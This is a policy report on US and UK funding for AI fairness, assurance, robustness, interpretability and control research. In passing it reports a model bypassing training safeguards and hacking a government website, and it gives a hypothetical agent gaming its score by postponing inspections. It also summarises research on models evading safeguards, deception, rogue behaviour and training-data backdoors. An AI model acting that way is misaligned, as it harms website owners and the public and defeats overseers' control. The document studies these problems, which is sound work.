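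Courts reversed some of the cancellations. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered NSF and other agencies to restore terminated grants to University of California researchers while their case continued. In August she ruled that NSF had violated that order by suspending grants at the university's Los Angeles campus. But her order protected only University of California researchers, and a federal judge in New York refused a similar request from a group of states that month, so a fairness researcher's chance of getting a grant back depended largely on where they worked. The Supreme Court then made such challenges harder. In a case about health research grants, a majority found that claims over terminated grants probably belonged in a specialised court for money claims against the government.

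### The dispute over the vocabulary

Officials defend these changes as a return to the proper purpose of public research. In their fiscal 2027 memo, Vought and Kratsios complained of "unfocused Federal investments weighed down by woke ideology" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House instructs agencies to prioritize emerging tech and ‘Gold Standard Science’*). They wanted research money to serve economic growth, quality of life and national security. The White House said in the Action Plan (AGORA text) that the AI systems it buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas", and blamed the Biden administration for heading towards onerous regulation.

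Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the NIST consortium while investigating one of its members, a nonprofit that had received NSF and Energy Department grants to support the "equitable use of AI". According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he argued that talk of fairness and "trustworthy and responsible AI" was meant to prepare a regulatory framework "that could be used for policing speech". NIST's 2023 invitation to members offers little support for that claim. Its closest passage mentions guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI output. The risk framework that the consortium supported is also voluntary.

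NIST's own chapter contains a better argument for the officials' side. NIST acknowledged that fairness standards are hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and uses. If an agency funds research to make hiring models fair, someone has to choose a standard, such as equal acceptance rates for every group or equal error rates, and that choice is partly political. An elected government can reasonably object to leaving the choice to grant reviewers.

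That is a weaker reason for ending research that only measures what a model does. Researchers can report how often the hospital's model rejects equally qualified applicants over fifty without deciding what gap would be acceptable. The White House also still wants bias studied. In the Action Plan, it asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Those evaluations also depend on values, though ones most Americans would share.

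An article in Tech Policy Press argued that turning away from AI's "most documented harms" while research funding is shrinking would leave workers, women, children and people of colour, among others, vulnerable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia" and warned that it could drive American scientists abroad, Biometric Update reported. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, compared the policy to a Trojan horse whose handsome message about American leadership hides the dismantling of federal responsibility and funding. Britain made a related choice in February 2025, when it said its renamed AI Security Institute would no longer focus on bias (Fortune, 2025).

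The critics are right that hiring discrimination is easier to document than many of the harms that now get official attention, such as loss of control over a future system. They have shown that funders withdrew support, but not that more people suffered discrimination as a result. Companies, foundations and state governments can also pay for fairness tests, and employers that face lawsuits have their own reasons to run them.

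There is little direct evidence that the vocabulary slowed innovation. The industry letter suggests the opposite, though its signatories had an interest in keeping a voluntary guide they already knew how to follow. The White House partly agreed with the signatories. In the AGORA text, it attributed slow adoption of AI in sectors such as healthcare to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear governance and risk standards, as well as to complex regulation. The OECD's members had made much the same argument for trustworthy AI in 2019, writing that people would be slow to adopt systems they didn't trust.

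## Assurance

A hospital or bank that distrusts AI won't buy a system without assurance, which is evidence that the system meets stated requirements. Since 2021 the British government has been trying to build an industry that supplies this evidence. American defence researchers also say they want assurance, but they mean something closer to a mathematical proof.

### How much a test can support

Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage model that reads each arriving patient's notes and flags emergencies. The company claims the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

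Safety is a property of the system and depends on whether the model harms patients, regardless of what anyone has measured. Evaluation, such as running the model on old records and counting its misses, is one source of evidence. An audit is a check by an outsider, who might count the misses again and ask where the records came from. Assurance covers the whole argument from the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions, in a form that the hospital can examine. Engineers call the written version an assurance case, which *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) defines as a "chain of reasoning to establish a claim with given evidence".

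Say the company tests the model on 100 past emergencies and it catches every one. That sounds convincing, but a model that misses exactly 1 in 100 would also get a perfect score with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the company needs a number of emergencies n for which 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so the test needs 299 emergencies and no misses. The company can then state its claim with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a model with a miss rate of 1 percent or more would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time. That isn't the same as a 95 percent probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on how good such models usually are.

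Every miss raises the number of cases needed.

| Emergencies tested | Misses | Chance that a model missing exactly 1 in 100 does at least this well | Enough for 95 percent confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 36.60% | No |
| 299 | 0 | 4.95% | Yes |
| 473 | 1 | 4.98% | Yes |
| 628 | 2 | 4.98% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.61% | No |

Five misses in 1,000 is half the permitted rate but still falls just short, though four would have been enough. These counts include only emergencies, so if 1 patient in 20 is an emergency, the company needs nearly 6,000 patient records to find 299 emergencies.

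The arithmetic depends on three assumptions, and a bigger sample won't make them true. The records have to resemble the hospital's own patients. If only 30 of the 299 emergencies were children, a perfect score on those 30 shows only that the miss rate for children is probably below about 1 in 10, which is far weaker than the advertised claim. The cases have to be independent, so six visits by one patient shouldn't count as six cases. The labels must also be correct. If they came from triage nurses, the test leaves out every emergency the nurses overlooked, and those are probably the hard ones.

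The company must also sell the version it tested and report its failed attempts. If it tests five versions, each on a fresh sample of 299, and each has a true miss rate of 1 in 100, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

### A British industry

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the British government's advisory body on data and AI, published a roadmap to an AI assurance "ecosystem". In this ecosystem, firms would check other companies' AI, much as accountants check their books. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its first study of this market in November 2024.

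The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) draws on the study. It puts the market at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in. Ministers hoped for £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year for 11 years. The roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 British assurance firms and doesn't reconcile it with the 524, so the size of the industry depends a good deal on which firms are counted.

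The government acknowledged that the quality of what these firms sell was "currently unclear". It cited a World Privacy Forum report, which found that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Britain's national accreditation service had not approved any of the organisations that issued certificates in assurance skills. A hospital therefore has little way of telling a careful assessor from a careless one. If the triage company chooses and pays the assessor, lenient assessors may well get more work.

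Officials considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. They chose to start with people, and suggested auditors first because auditing was relatively mature. Certifying methods seemed premature, since experts hadn't settled on best practice and a certificate might imply that they had. By September 2026 a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to *One year on* (2026), an event notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

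The 2025 roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The main commitment since then is a £10.5 million contract (before VAT) with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. DSIT's procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records that the department signed the contract on January 21, 2026. It runs for four years from April, at about £2.6 million a year. DSIT awarded it without a competition because it said there was no reasonable alternative supplier. One of the contract's performance targets is at least three research outputs a year, a low target for that money.

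It is unclear how much of the fund remains. NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that it forms part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. But in September techUK still described the fund as about to open for applications. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry from July, marks the fund as active and lists no awards. NPL may pass some of the money on, since its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, a notice for an event on November 10, mentions "future funding and support opportunities".

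The new centre is also meant to study different problems from those that earlier assurance funding covered. In 2024 the department put more than £465,000 into four projects on bias in hiring, finance, healthcare and higher education, according to the UK government's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced*. The measurement centre has more than 20 times that amount, and its contract gives priority to highly capable AI. Researchers who audit hiring software and those who test frontier models can both say they work on assurance, but those who test frontier models now have a much better chance of getting British funding.

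In both cases the government's main argument was economic. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the centre would help speed up adoption. The roadmap left the security risks of the most advanced models to AISI's own testing.

### An American guarantee

A test of 299 cases is manageable only because a 1 percent failure rate is fairly high. To support a rate below one in a million in the same way, a company would need about three million trials without a failure. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, faced this problem with vehicles that drive or fly themselves. When DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme, it warned that proving safety by trials alone could take millions of trials, perhaps over decades. Neema, the programme's manager, quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that testing driverless cars this way would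 take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

Engineers could already write an assurance case for an electronic brake controlled by the driver's foot, but not for one controlled by a neural network that processes images of the road, because they couldn't predict what the network would do with an unfamiliar image. Neema planned to treat evidence about the network as conditional. The designers would prove that the vehicle was safe as long as certain conditions held, and a separate monitor would check those conditions while the vehicle was moving. If they failed, for example because mud covered the camera, the monitor would trigger a safe response such as stopping. By the last phase, which he scheduled to end in 2022, Neema wanted to reduce the number of physical trials needed by a factor of 1,000. His targets were illustrative, and bidders were to propose their own.

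DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first 18 months of work. On a small test aircraft that Boeing supplied, the researchers' software detected an obstacle during taxiing and found a route around it. It also stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. Another team used computer-checked proofs to verify how an army vehicle distinguished the ground from obstacles. Neema said the tools still needed work before real use, including better coverage of hazards. DARPA's account gives no failure rates, so the table's analysis of the triage model can't be repeated for the aircraft. It gives no costs either, but SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts that contractor's own share at $2.02 million.

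DARPA wants a different kind of proof from its new programme, CLARA. Grosof (2026) presented the programme to potential bidders in February, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. He defined assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability", which is much narrower than the British use of the word. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from written rules and can show the proof of each one. The programme page, *CLARA* (DARPA, 2026), criticises the common practice of tacking reasoning tools onto a language model. DARPA wants researchers to build the logic into the learning itself.

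CLARA would require the triage model to give a proof for each patient, even if it had a perfect score on 299 emergencies. A nurse with no training in logic should be able to follow the proof, which could use a rule such as that chest pain with a certain heart reading counts as an emergency. Grosof also required that a team's system make no more errors than the best existing one, and that its computing time not grow exponentially as the problem gets bigger. The limit on computing time is hard to meet because reasoning with probabilities can quickly become unmanageable. In Grosof's example, a full table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements has 2^600 entries, but if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, about 61,000 entries are enough.

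CLARA's budget is only partly public. Each winning team can receive at most $2 million over two years and has to pay for its own computing out of that, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). When a bidder asked whether to expect four, eight or sixteen teams, DARPA answered that the number would depend on the proposals and the available funds. Eight full awards would total $16 million. DARPA (2026) set June 16 as the target date for awards, but it doesn't appear to have named any winners.

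The Pentagon also pays for similar research without using the word. In October, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reported a $7.5 million, five-year defence award to a group of universities for combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning.

### Why the term has lasted

Britain and the United States have both continued to fund assurance through changes of government. A Conservative government published the first British roadmap, and a Labour government published the second. Assured Autonomy began in Trump's first term, and its schedule extended into Biden's. CLARA began in Trump's second term.

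The usual explanation is that powerful customers want assurance. In Britain, techUK says, investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and procurement teams write AI governance into contracts. The military wants it because officers are slow to adopt systems that nobody can explain or verify, according to *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics' report on CLARA. An insurer that wants to know how often a triage model will miss a heart attack doesn't have to take a side on fairness or "woke" AI, and neither do the other customers.

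This is plausible, but the evidence for industry demand comes largely from a trade association with a stake in it. The UK government wrote in its roadmap that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak, which is why it offered public money. The White House also dropped the word "assurance" from the AI entry of its technology list in August 2026, six months after CLARA's launch. The word does appear in AI Forge, an American research programme, but in the phrase "mission assurance". In the Pentagon that phrase usually means keeping whatever a mission depends on working through attacks and breakdowns, which is very different from proving that a model meets a specification.

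### What nobody specified

Critics object that assurance certifies only what someone has already specified. For the triage claim, a model that flags every patient would miss no emergencies, so it would pass the 299-case test and still be useless. The hospital can add a limit on false alarms, but only if it anticipates the problem.

Proofs have the same weakness. Grosof gave an example of a safeguard that CLARA could build into a weapons system, a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system followed the rule given what its sensors reported, but not that the sensors had recognised the bus or that the rule should also have covered ambulances. One bidder asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack may put a school bus at risk. DARPA replied that the programme was about attaching probabilities, and bounds on them,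 to a system's conclusions. It didn't name a threshold, and it is hard to see how a research agency could, since that is a decision for commanders and lawyers.

Researchers can partly address dangers that no one has anticipated. Assured Autonomy funded simulations designed to provoke unexpected behaviour, and its monitors could react to a strange camera image that no one had listed beforehand. Writing requirements down also lets outsiders see what is missing, as with the false alarms. Written requirements work best for a system with one job, such as triage or taxiing. A general-purpose chatbot can be asked for almost anything, so nobody can list all its requirements, and an assessor can only test for dangers that someone has thought of.

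## Robustness, interpretability and control

An AI system in everyday use will meet situations that its requirements don't cover. Research on robustness, interpretability and control aims partly to make those situations less dangerous. The White House named the three topics together in its budget memo for fiscal 2027 and again in its August 2026 technology list, and DARPA now has a programme, AI Forge, that covers all three. But a system can have one of these properties without the others.

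### What each term covers

Suppose an army uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance for its helicopters. The agent reads sensor data from each aircraft, decides which ones need work and books the hangar.

The agent is robust if it keeps making good schedules when conditions change, for example when the helicopters move to a desert where sand wears out the engines faster. It is adversarially robust if it also copes with someone who is trying to make it fail, such as a saboteur who alters the sensor data to keep a damaged helicopter flying. Researchers often define this second property mathematically. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let δ be the attacker's change to that input. The model is robust at x if

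f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the size of the largest change the attacker can make. Nothing in this definition requires f(x) to be correct. A model that declares every helicopter fit to fly satisfies it perfectly, because no tampering can change its answer. Researchers therefore usually measure robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Even that figure says nothing about a saboteur who leaves the sensors alone and sends the agent a forged order. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report on the programme's research challenges, has a broader definition that would cover the forged order: keeping "integrity and intended performance" under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary.

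A robust agent can still be opaque. It might correctly ground a helicopter despite tampering, but if the mechanics don't know why it did so, they will find it hard to predict when it will be wrong.

DARPA counts both studying what happens inside a model and studying its behaviour from outside as interpretability. But understanding a system doesn't make it pursue the right goal. Suppose the army scores an AI agent on how many helicopters it lists as available. The agent may learn to postpone inspections, because an aircraft under inspection doesn't count as available. With perfect interpretability, engineers could see why it was doing this, but it would continue until they changed the goal.

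DARPA would call that a failure of control. The AI Forge report defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". These include specifying goals, preventing unintended behaviour, correcting a system quickly and keeping human oversight workable as systems become more capable. The postponed inspections are an example of specification gaming, and DARPA calls the badly chosen target behind them goal misspecification. DARPA also lists goal misgeneralization, but describes it loosely as a learned capability that fails in a new situation. Researchers usually use the term for a more worrying problem, in which a system stays capable in the new situation but uses its ability to pursue the wrong goal.

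Some AI safety researchers use "control" in a narrower sense. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, examines how developers could prevent serious harm even if a model deliberately tried to get round their safeguards. A researcher using the word this way would assume that the helicopter agent might secretly want to keep unsafe aircraft flying, and would ask whether it could succeed. Giving the agent a better goal is a different task, which most researchers call alignment. DARPA's definition includes both, so a grant for "control" could fund work on either problem.

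Neither sense of control requires the human intent to be good. If a commander tells the agent to skip inspections so that the fleet looks ready for a minister's visit, a perfectly controlled agent will skip them. "Human intent" also leaves open whose intent counts when the commander and the chief mechanic disagree.

### Three earlier programmes

The American government funded these topics well before it listed them together. DARPA announced its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in August 2016, and research teams worked on it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA was concerned that intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles had no way to judge the recommendations they received from machines. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their outputs, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Oregon State University's share of the funding was $6.5 million.

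The teams tested their explanations on thousands of people. Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, who had helped run or evaluate the programme, wrote in a 2021 retrospective that people preferred systems that gave explanations but did not always perform better with them. Explanations helped most when the task was hard or the AI was wrong, but could hinder people when they took too much effort to read. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that no single method of explanation suited every user and task.

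A convincing explanation of a model's decision can also be false. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps that are supposed to mark the parts of an image behind a model's decision. They replaced a trained network's internal values with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned, yet some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat map. The maps from those methods evidently reflected edges in the image and little of the model's reasoning.

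DARPA announced GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, in February 2019. It wanted GARD's teams to explain why models were so easy to fool and to find defences that worked against many attacks at once. At the time, researchers kept proposing defences against manipulated inputs that other researchers then broke. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt.

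GARD's most useful results were probably its testing tools. The contractor Two Six Technologies built a testbed called Armory, and IBM extended its library of attacks and defences. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, assembled more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns meant to fool object detectors. DARPA made these tools public in 2021, and by 2024 it was handing the programme's work to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Despite its name, the programme produced no general guarantee of robustness. In 2026 DARPA still listed credible measurement of robustness as an unsolved problem.

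NSF opened its own programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023. It planned $20 million in grants, partly from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced the first $10.9 million that October. NSF asked for systems that would stay safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen, and invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside tests would miss. It was therefore offering money for interpretability as safety research more than two years before the White House made interpretability a priority in its own right.

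NSF also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of improving general performance. That made it harder to relabel performance research as safety research, because a team with a more accurate vision model for cars couldn't just argue that it would prevent crashes. The grants went to separate academic projects, so the programme has no single result to compare with GARD's tools.

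### From the AI Action Plan to fifteen challenges

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short passage on the three topics. It says that the inner workings of the most advanced models are poorly understood, and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends three steps, without a budget or deadline for any of them. DARPA would lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" with CAISI and NSF, the next national AI research plan would give the topics priority, and academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems at a hackathon.

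Policy researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) liked the idea. Joe O'Brien called it "great to see" and asked the government to add topics that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents interact. His colleague Jenny Marron warned that the plan could be hard to carry out because agencies had lost money and staff and would have to make trade-offs.

DARPA and its partners then developed a programme from the sentence. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA says the participants agreed on the research challenges, and that it also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. It does not mention any universities at the workshop, although universities are to lead the research.

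The resulting report came out on June 1. It has five challenges for each topic, which the table puts in plain words.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find what inside a model causes its decisions | Make models that keep to their operators' intent and ask for help when unsure | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that build up over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of a system came from | Withstand opponents that learn and adapt |
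| Automate explanations without producing plausible false ones | Limit what an untrustworthy agent can do | Keep a group of agents working when an enemy has taken over some of them |
| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Correct an agent while it is working | Protect systems that keep learning while in use |
| Judge scientific results from AI that knows more than the experts | Design tests that predict behaviour in real use | Measure robustness well enough to certify a system |

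In the first interpretability challenge, DARPA tries to get beyond the kind of explanation that worried XAI's critics. It complains that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. For the helicopter agent, such a method might show that a vibration reading was associated with grounding an aircraft. DARPA wants researchers to establish which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism would behave under stress, so that engineers could predict what the agent would do with a faulty sensor.

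In its challenge on corrupted training data, DARPA acknowledges that nobody can check all the text and images that go into a large model. It notes that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden flaw that appears only in particular circumstances. It therefore asks for ways to limit the damage from undetected bad data.

The control column combines several kinds of work. Limiting an untrustworthy agent is control in the narrow sense, and DARPA attributed the distrust to "internal misalignment" or unpredictable behaviour during long tasks. Keeping a model to its operators' intent is closer to alignment. Recording where a system's parts came from is mostly a supply-chain matter, and a university could do excellent work on it without learning much about whether people could stop a powerful agent. Anyone adding up American spending on "control" will therefore have to look at the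 individual projects.

### How universities apply

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published on the same day as the report, asked universities what they could contribute and set a deadline three weeks later. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". They are weaker evidence than that, because a response was at most eight pages long and committed the university to nothing. American universities are also short of federal grants, so many would probably answer any request that might lead to one.

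The actual competition works as follows, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the company that runs the programme's online platform.

1. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, sends the call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum.
2. Each university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one of the challenges.
3. A governing council chooses which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and then picks the winners.
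4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner.
5. The winners work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

Each university can submit only one abstract, whatever its size. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore has to choose among all its AI groups, while a small college may have only one interested professor. Universities can submit again in later rounds, which the organisers expect to hold about every six months.

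Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and national laboratories can't take part. Companies can join as partners if Riverside Research approves. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can work on a project but need approval before the pitch stage. Because many doctoral students in the field come from abroad, these rules will exclude some people and delay others.

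GovSignals says AI Forge teams should release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, and all of the work must qualify as fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish. A safety researcher in Toronto could therefore use the software from an AI Forge project, even though they can't lead one.

### Awards and budget

DARPA said in June that there would be several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". The first round has a lower limit of $1.5 million per project, including the university's overhead, according to GovSignals. Computing doesn't count toward that limit and has no fixed limit per project. Teams estimate how much they need and leave it out of the budget.

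There is no public sign that anyone has received an award. By late August 2026 the first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the forum's own site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In October DARPA's programme page still named no winners. The council may have chosen winners without announcing them, since contract negotiations come after selection.

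DARPA hasn't published a total budget either. The Pentagon has given one figure for the programme, in a press release that Newsroom America lists under October 8. The release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, includes "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the initial areas of interest in a new agreement between NSF and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The department did not say how many years the $40 million covers, which agency will pay it or whether any of it is under contract.

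If all $40 million went to projects, it would pay for 26 at the first round's limit. At $3 million each, it would pay for 13, fewer than one per challenge. The number will be lower if the money also has to cover Riverside Research's costs or the computing.

The topics may also have changed already. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, another page for the same forum, lists AI assurance as a fourth topic. That page is probably the later one, because it includes "Super Intelligence" in CAISI's name, which matches the vocabulary NIST had adopted by October. If so, assurance became a research programme heading within months of disappearing from the AI entry of the technology list.

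### Whether this is safety research

AI Forge's questions are a good reason to call it safety research. In the report, DARPA asks how to keep "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". It wants tests for deception and for goals that drift over time, and estimates of the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. DARPA also considers what would happen if an automated scientist "exhibits rogue behavior". People who worry about losing control of AI have been asking for this work for years, and most of them wouldn't mind who paid for it. Funding for most of the fifteen challenges would count as safety funding however DARPA described it, because their purpose is to stop AI systems from failing dangerously.

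Defence money also has practical advantages. Through AI Forge, DARPA promises academics access to the most advanced models and to computing on a scale that few universities can afford. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, argued in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that research needing both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work is difficult for a company or a university to pursue alone. Armed forces also demand more reliable agents than chatbot companies do, because an army will lose crews if the agent deciding which helicopters may fly fails once in a thousand tasks.

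DARPA justifies its work on these problems by arguing that industry underfunds them because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, since leading AI companies already do some of this work. The argument is stronger for problems that matter mainly to governments, such as how an agent should handle files at several levels of secrecy.

Military use may narrow the research because of who sets the questions. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors of AI Forge, and all but NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence bodies. AI companies also helped define the challenges, and DARPA tells them that taking part is a way to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. The companies could therefore influence the tests that their own products will face. When NSF ran its fairness programme with Amazon, by contrast, it did not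 let Amazon help choose the winners. GovSignals's account of the process doesn't name the members of AI Forge's governing council, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies have a vote.

DARPA also takes military deployment for granted in several challenges. The clearest example is the challenge on systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt with false data. DARPA states that this challenge "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. A team can study how to make such a system safer, but whether an army should use one at all is outside the challenge's scope. Elsewhere DARPA asks for safeguards that do not reduce mission performance. A civilian safety regulator might accept a slower system if it were safer. But if a researcher found that slowing an agent down was the only way to make it safe, that result would be useful and still not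 meet DARPA's brief.

The military setting also affects who gets an explanation. DARPA wants interpretability tools for operators, auditors and commanders. It barely considers the people affected by a decision, such as a family living near a target or an applicant who fails a security check. The challenge on groups of agents is similarly narrow. O'Brien had asked for work on how agents interact, and DARPA included the subject but concentrated on agents that an enemy has subverted. Agents can also cause trouble when nobody attacks them, for example if two scheduling systems keep reassigning the same spare parts.

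Another objection is that making AI safer may not reduce harm if people then use it more. DARPA's hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and NSF's assistant director, Erwin Gianchandani, says the programme will "propel advancements in AI capabilities". If better control methods halved an agent's rate of serious failures and the army then used it for three times as many decisions, the number of failures would rise by half. Greater use can also offset the safety gains from seat belts and aircraft autopilots, and few people would stop research on those. But the objection is stronger for weapons, because militaries can still choose not to automate a decision and DARPA expects systems to act faster than traditional human oversight allows.

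Oliver Guest and O'Brien, two of the researchers at IAPS, argued that the Action Plan's emphasis on winning a race adds to the problem by downplaying a danger the United States and China share: powerful AI systems operating outside anyone's control. They suggested that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make current systems comparatively easy to control. None of the fifteen challenges covers how to design such an agreement or how to check that the other side is keeping it.

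The narrowing affects some parts of the programme more than others. A method that shows what caused a model's decision would be as useful to a hospital as to an army, and the open licences would let a hospital use it. GARD is an encouraging precedent, since DARPA funded its testing tools to protect military systems and then made them available to everyone. The robustness challenges, which all assume an enemy, are more closely tied to military needs, as are the requirements that safeguards not reduce performance. Under AI Forge, a researcher can probably study the full question of how to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal, but will need another funder to study when an army should leave a decision to people.

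## Safety and security: the British institute

The British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, funds research on stopping AI systems from pursuing the wrong goal. When ministers changed the name, the institute dropped bias as a subject, but its grants for research on wrong goals have grown since then. At least one reporter wrongly concluded at the time that the institute was giving up on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer stop or correct an advanced system.

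### Accidents, attackers and escapes

Engineers usually separate safety from security by the source of the harm. Safety covers accidents, such as a hospital's triage model missing a heart attack, while security covers adversaries, such as a thief copying the model. The two need different tests because adversaries adapt. A perfect score on 299 random emergencies is good evidence about accidents, but an attacker will look for a case that the test left out.

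Safety and security can also be separated by what needs protecting. Safety specialists protect people from the system, while security specialists protect the system from anyone who might interfere with it. Both methods classify the heart attack and the thief the same way, but they give different results for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners. The fraudster is an adversary, which suggests security, but the pensioners need protection and the chatbot is unharmed, which suggests safety.

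The British government has classified this kind of misuse as both a safety problem and a security problem. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", and AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from malicious attack. Under those definitions, the fraud was a safety problem. In February 2025 ministers listed fraud among the risks "with security implications" that justified the institute's new name.

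The last two columns of the table apply the 2023 definitions and the 2025 statements to four cases.

| Case | Source of harm | What needs protecting | 2023 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A triage model misses a heart attack | Accident | Patients | Safety | Neither; a matter for assurance |
| A thief copies a company's model | Adversary | The AI system | Security | Security |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot | Adversary | The public | Safety | Security |
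| An AI agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to attack | The system itself | The website and its users | Safety | Security |

The last case is real. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The report mentions no human attacker. This was an accident by the first test, since nobody meant it to happen. But the model behaved like an attacker when it bypassed the safeguards, and a capable model that fails at one barrier may try another.

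The people who run the website need much the same defences whether the intruder is a criminal or a stray AI agent. OpenAI's engineers need to find out why the model broke in and train the next one not to. The intrusion is therefore a security problem for the victim and a safety problem for the developer. A government that classifies it as a security problem can still pay for both kinds of work, but it could also spend everything on stronger defences and never study the cause.

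Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that Britain's October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents". Investigating could include looking into causes, though "respond" sounds more like repairing the damage.

### Four names in two years

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of "accelerating the UK's capability" in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the institute's purpose "has always been the same", which is to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks.

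Some of the £100 million that the British government cited as AI safety spending was probably never safety funding. The government first announced the money to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI. By November 2023, DSIT was citing the same £100 million as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. Yet when the rest of the taskforce became the institute, DSIT kept two of the taskforce's original jobs: finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capability.

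The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Under limits set by DSIT, the institute would not regulate companies, declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release one.

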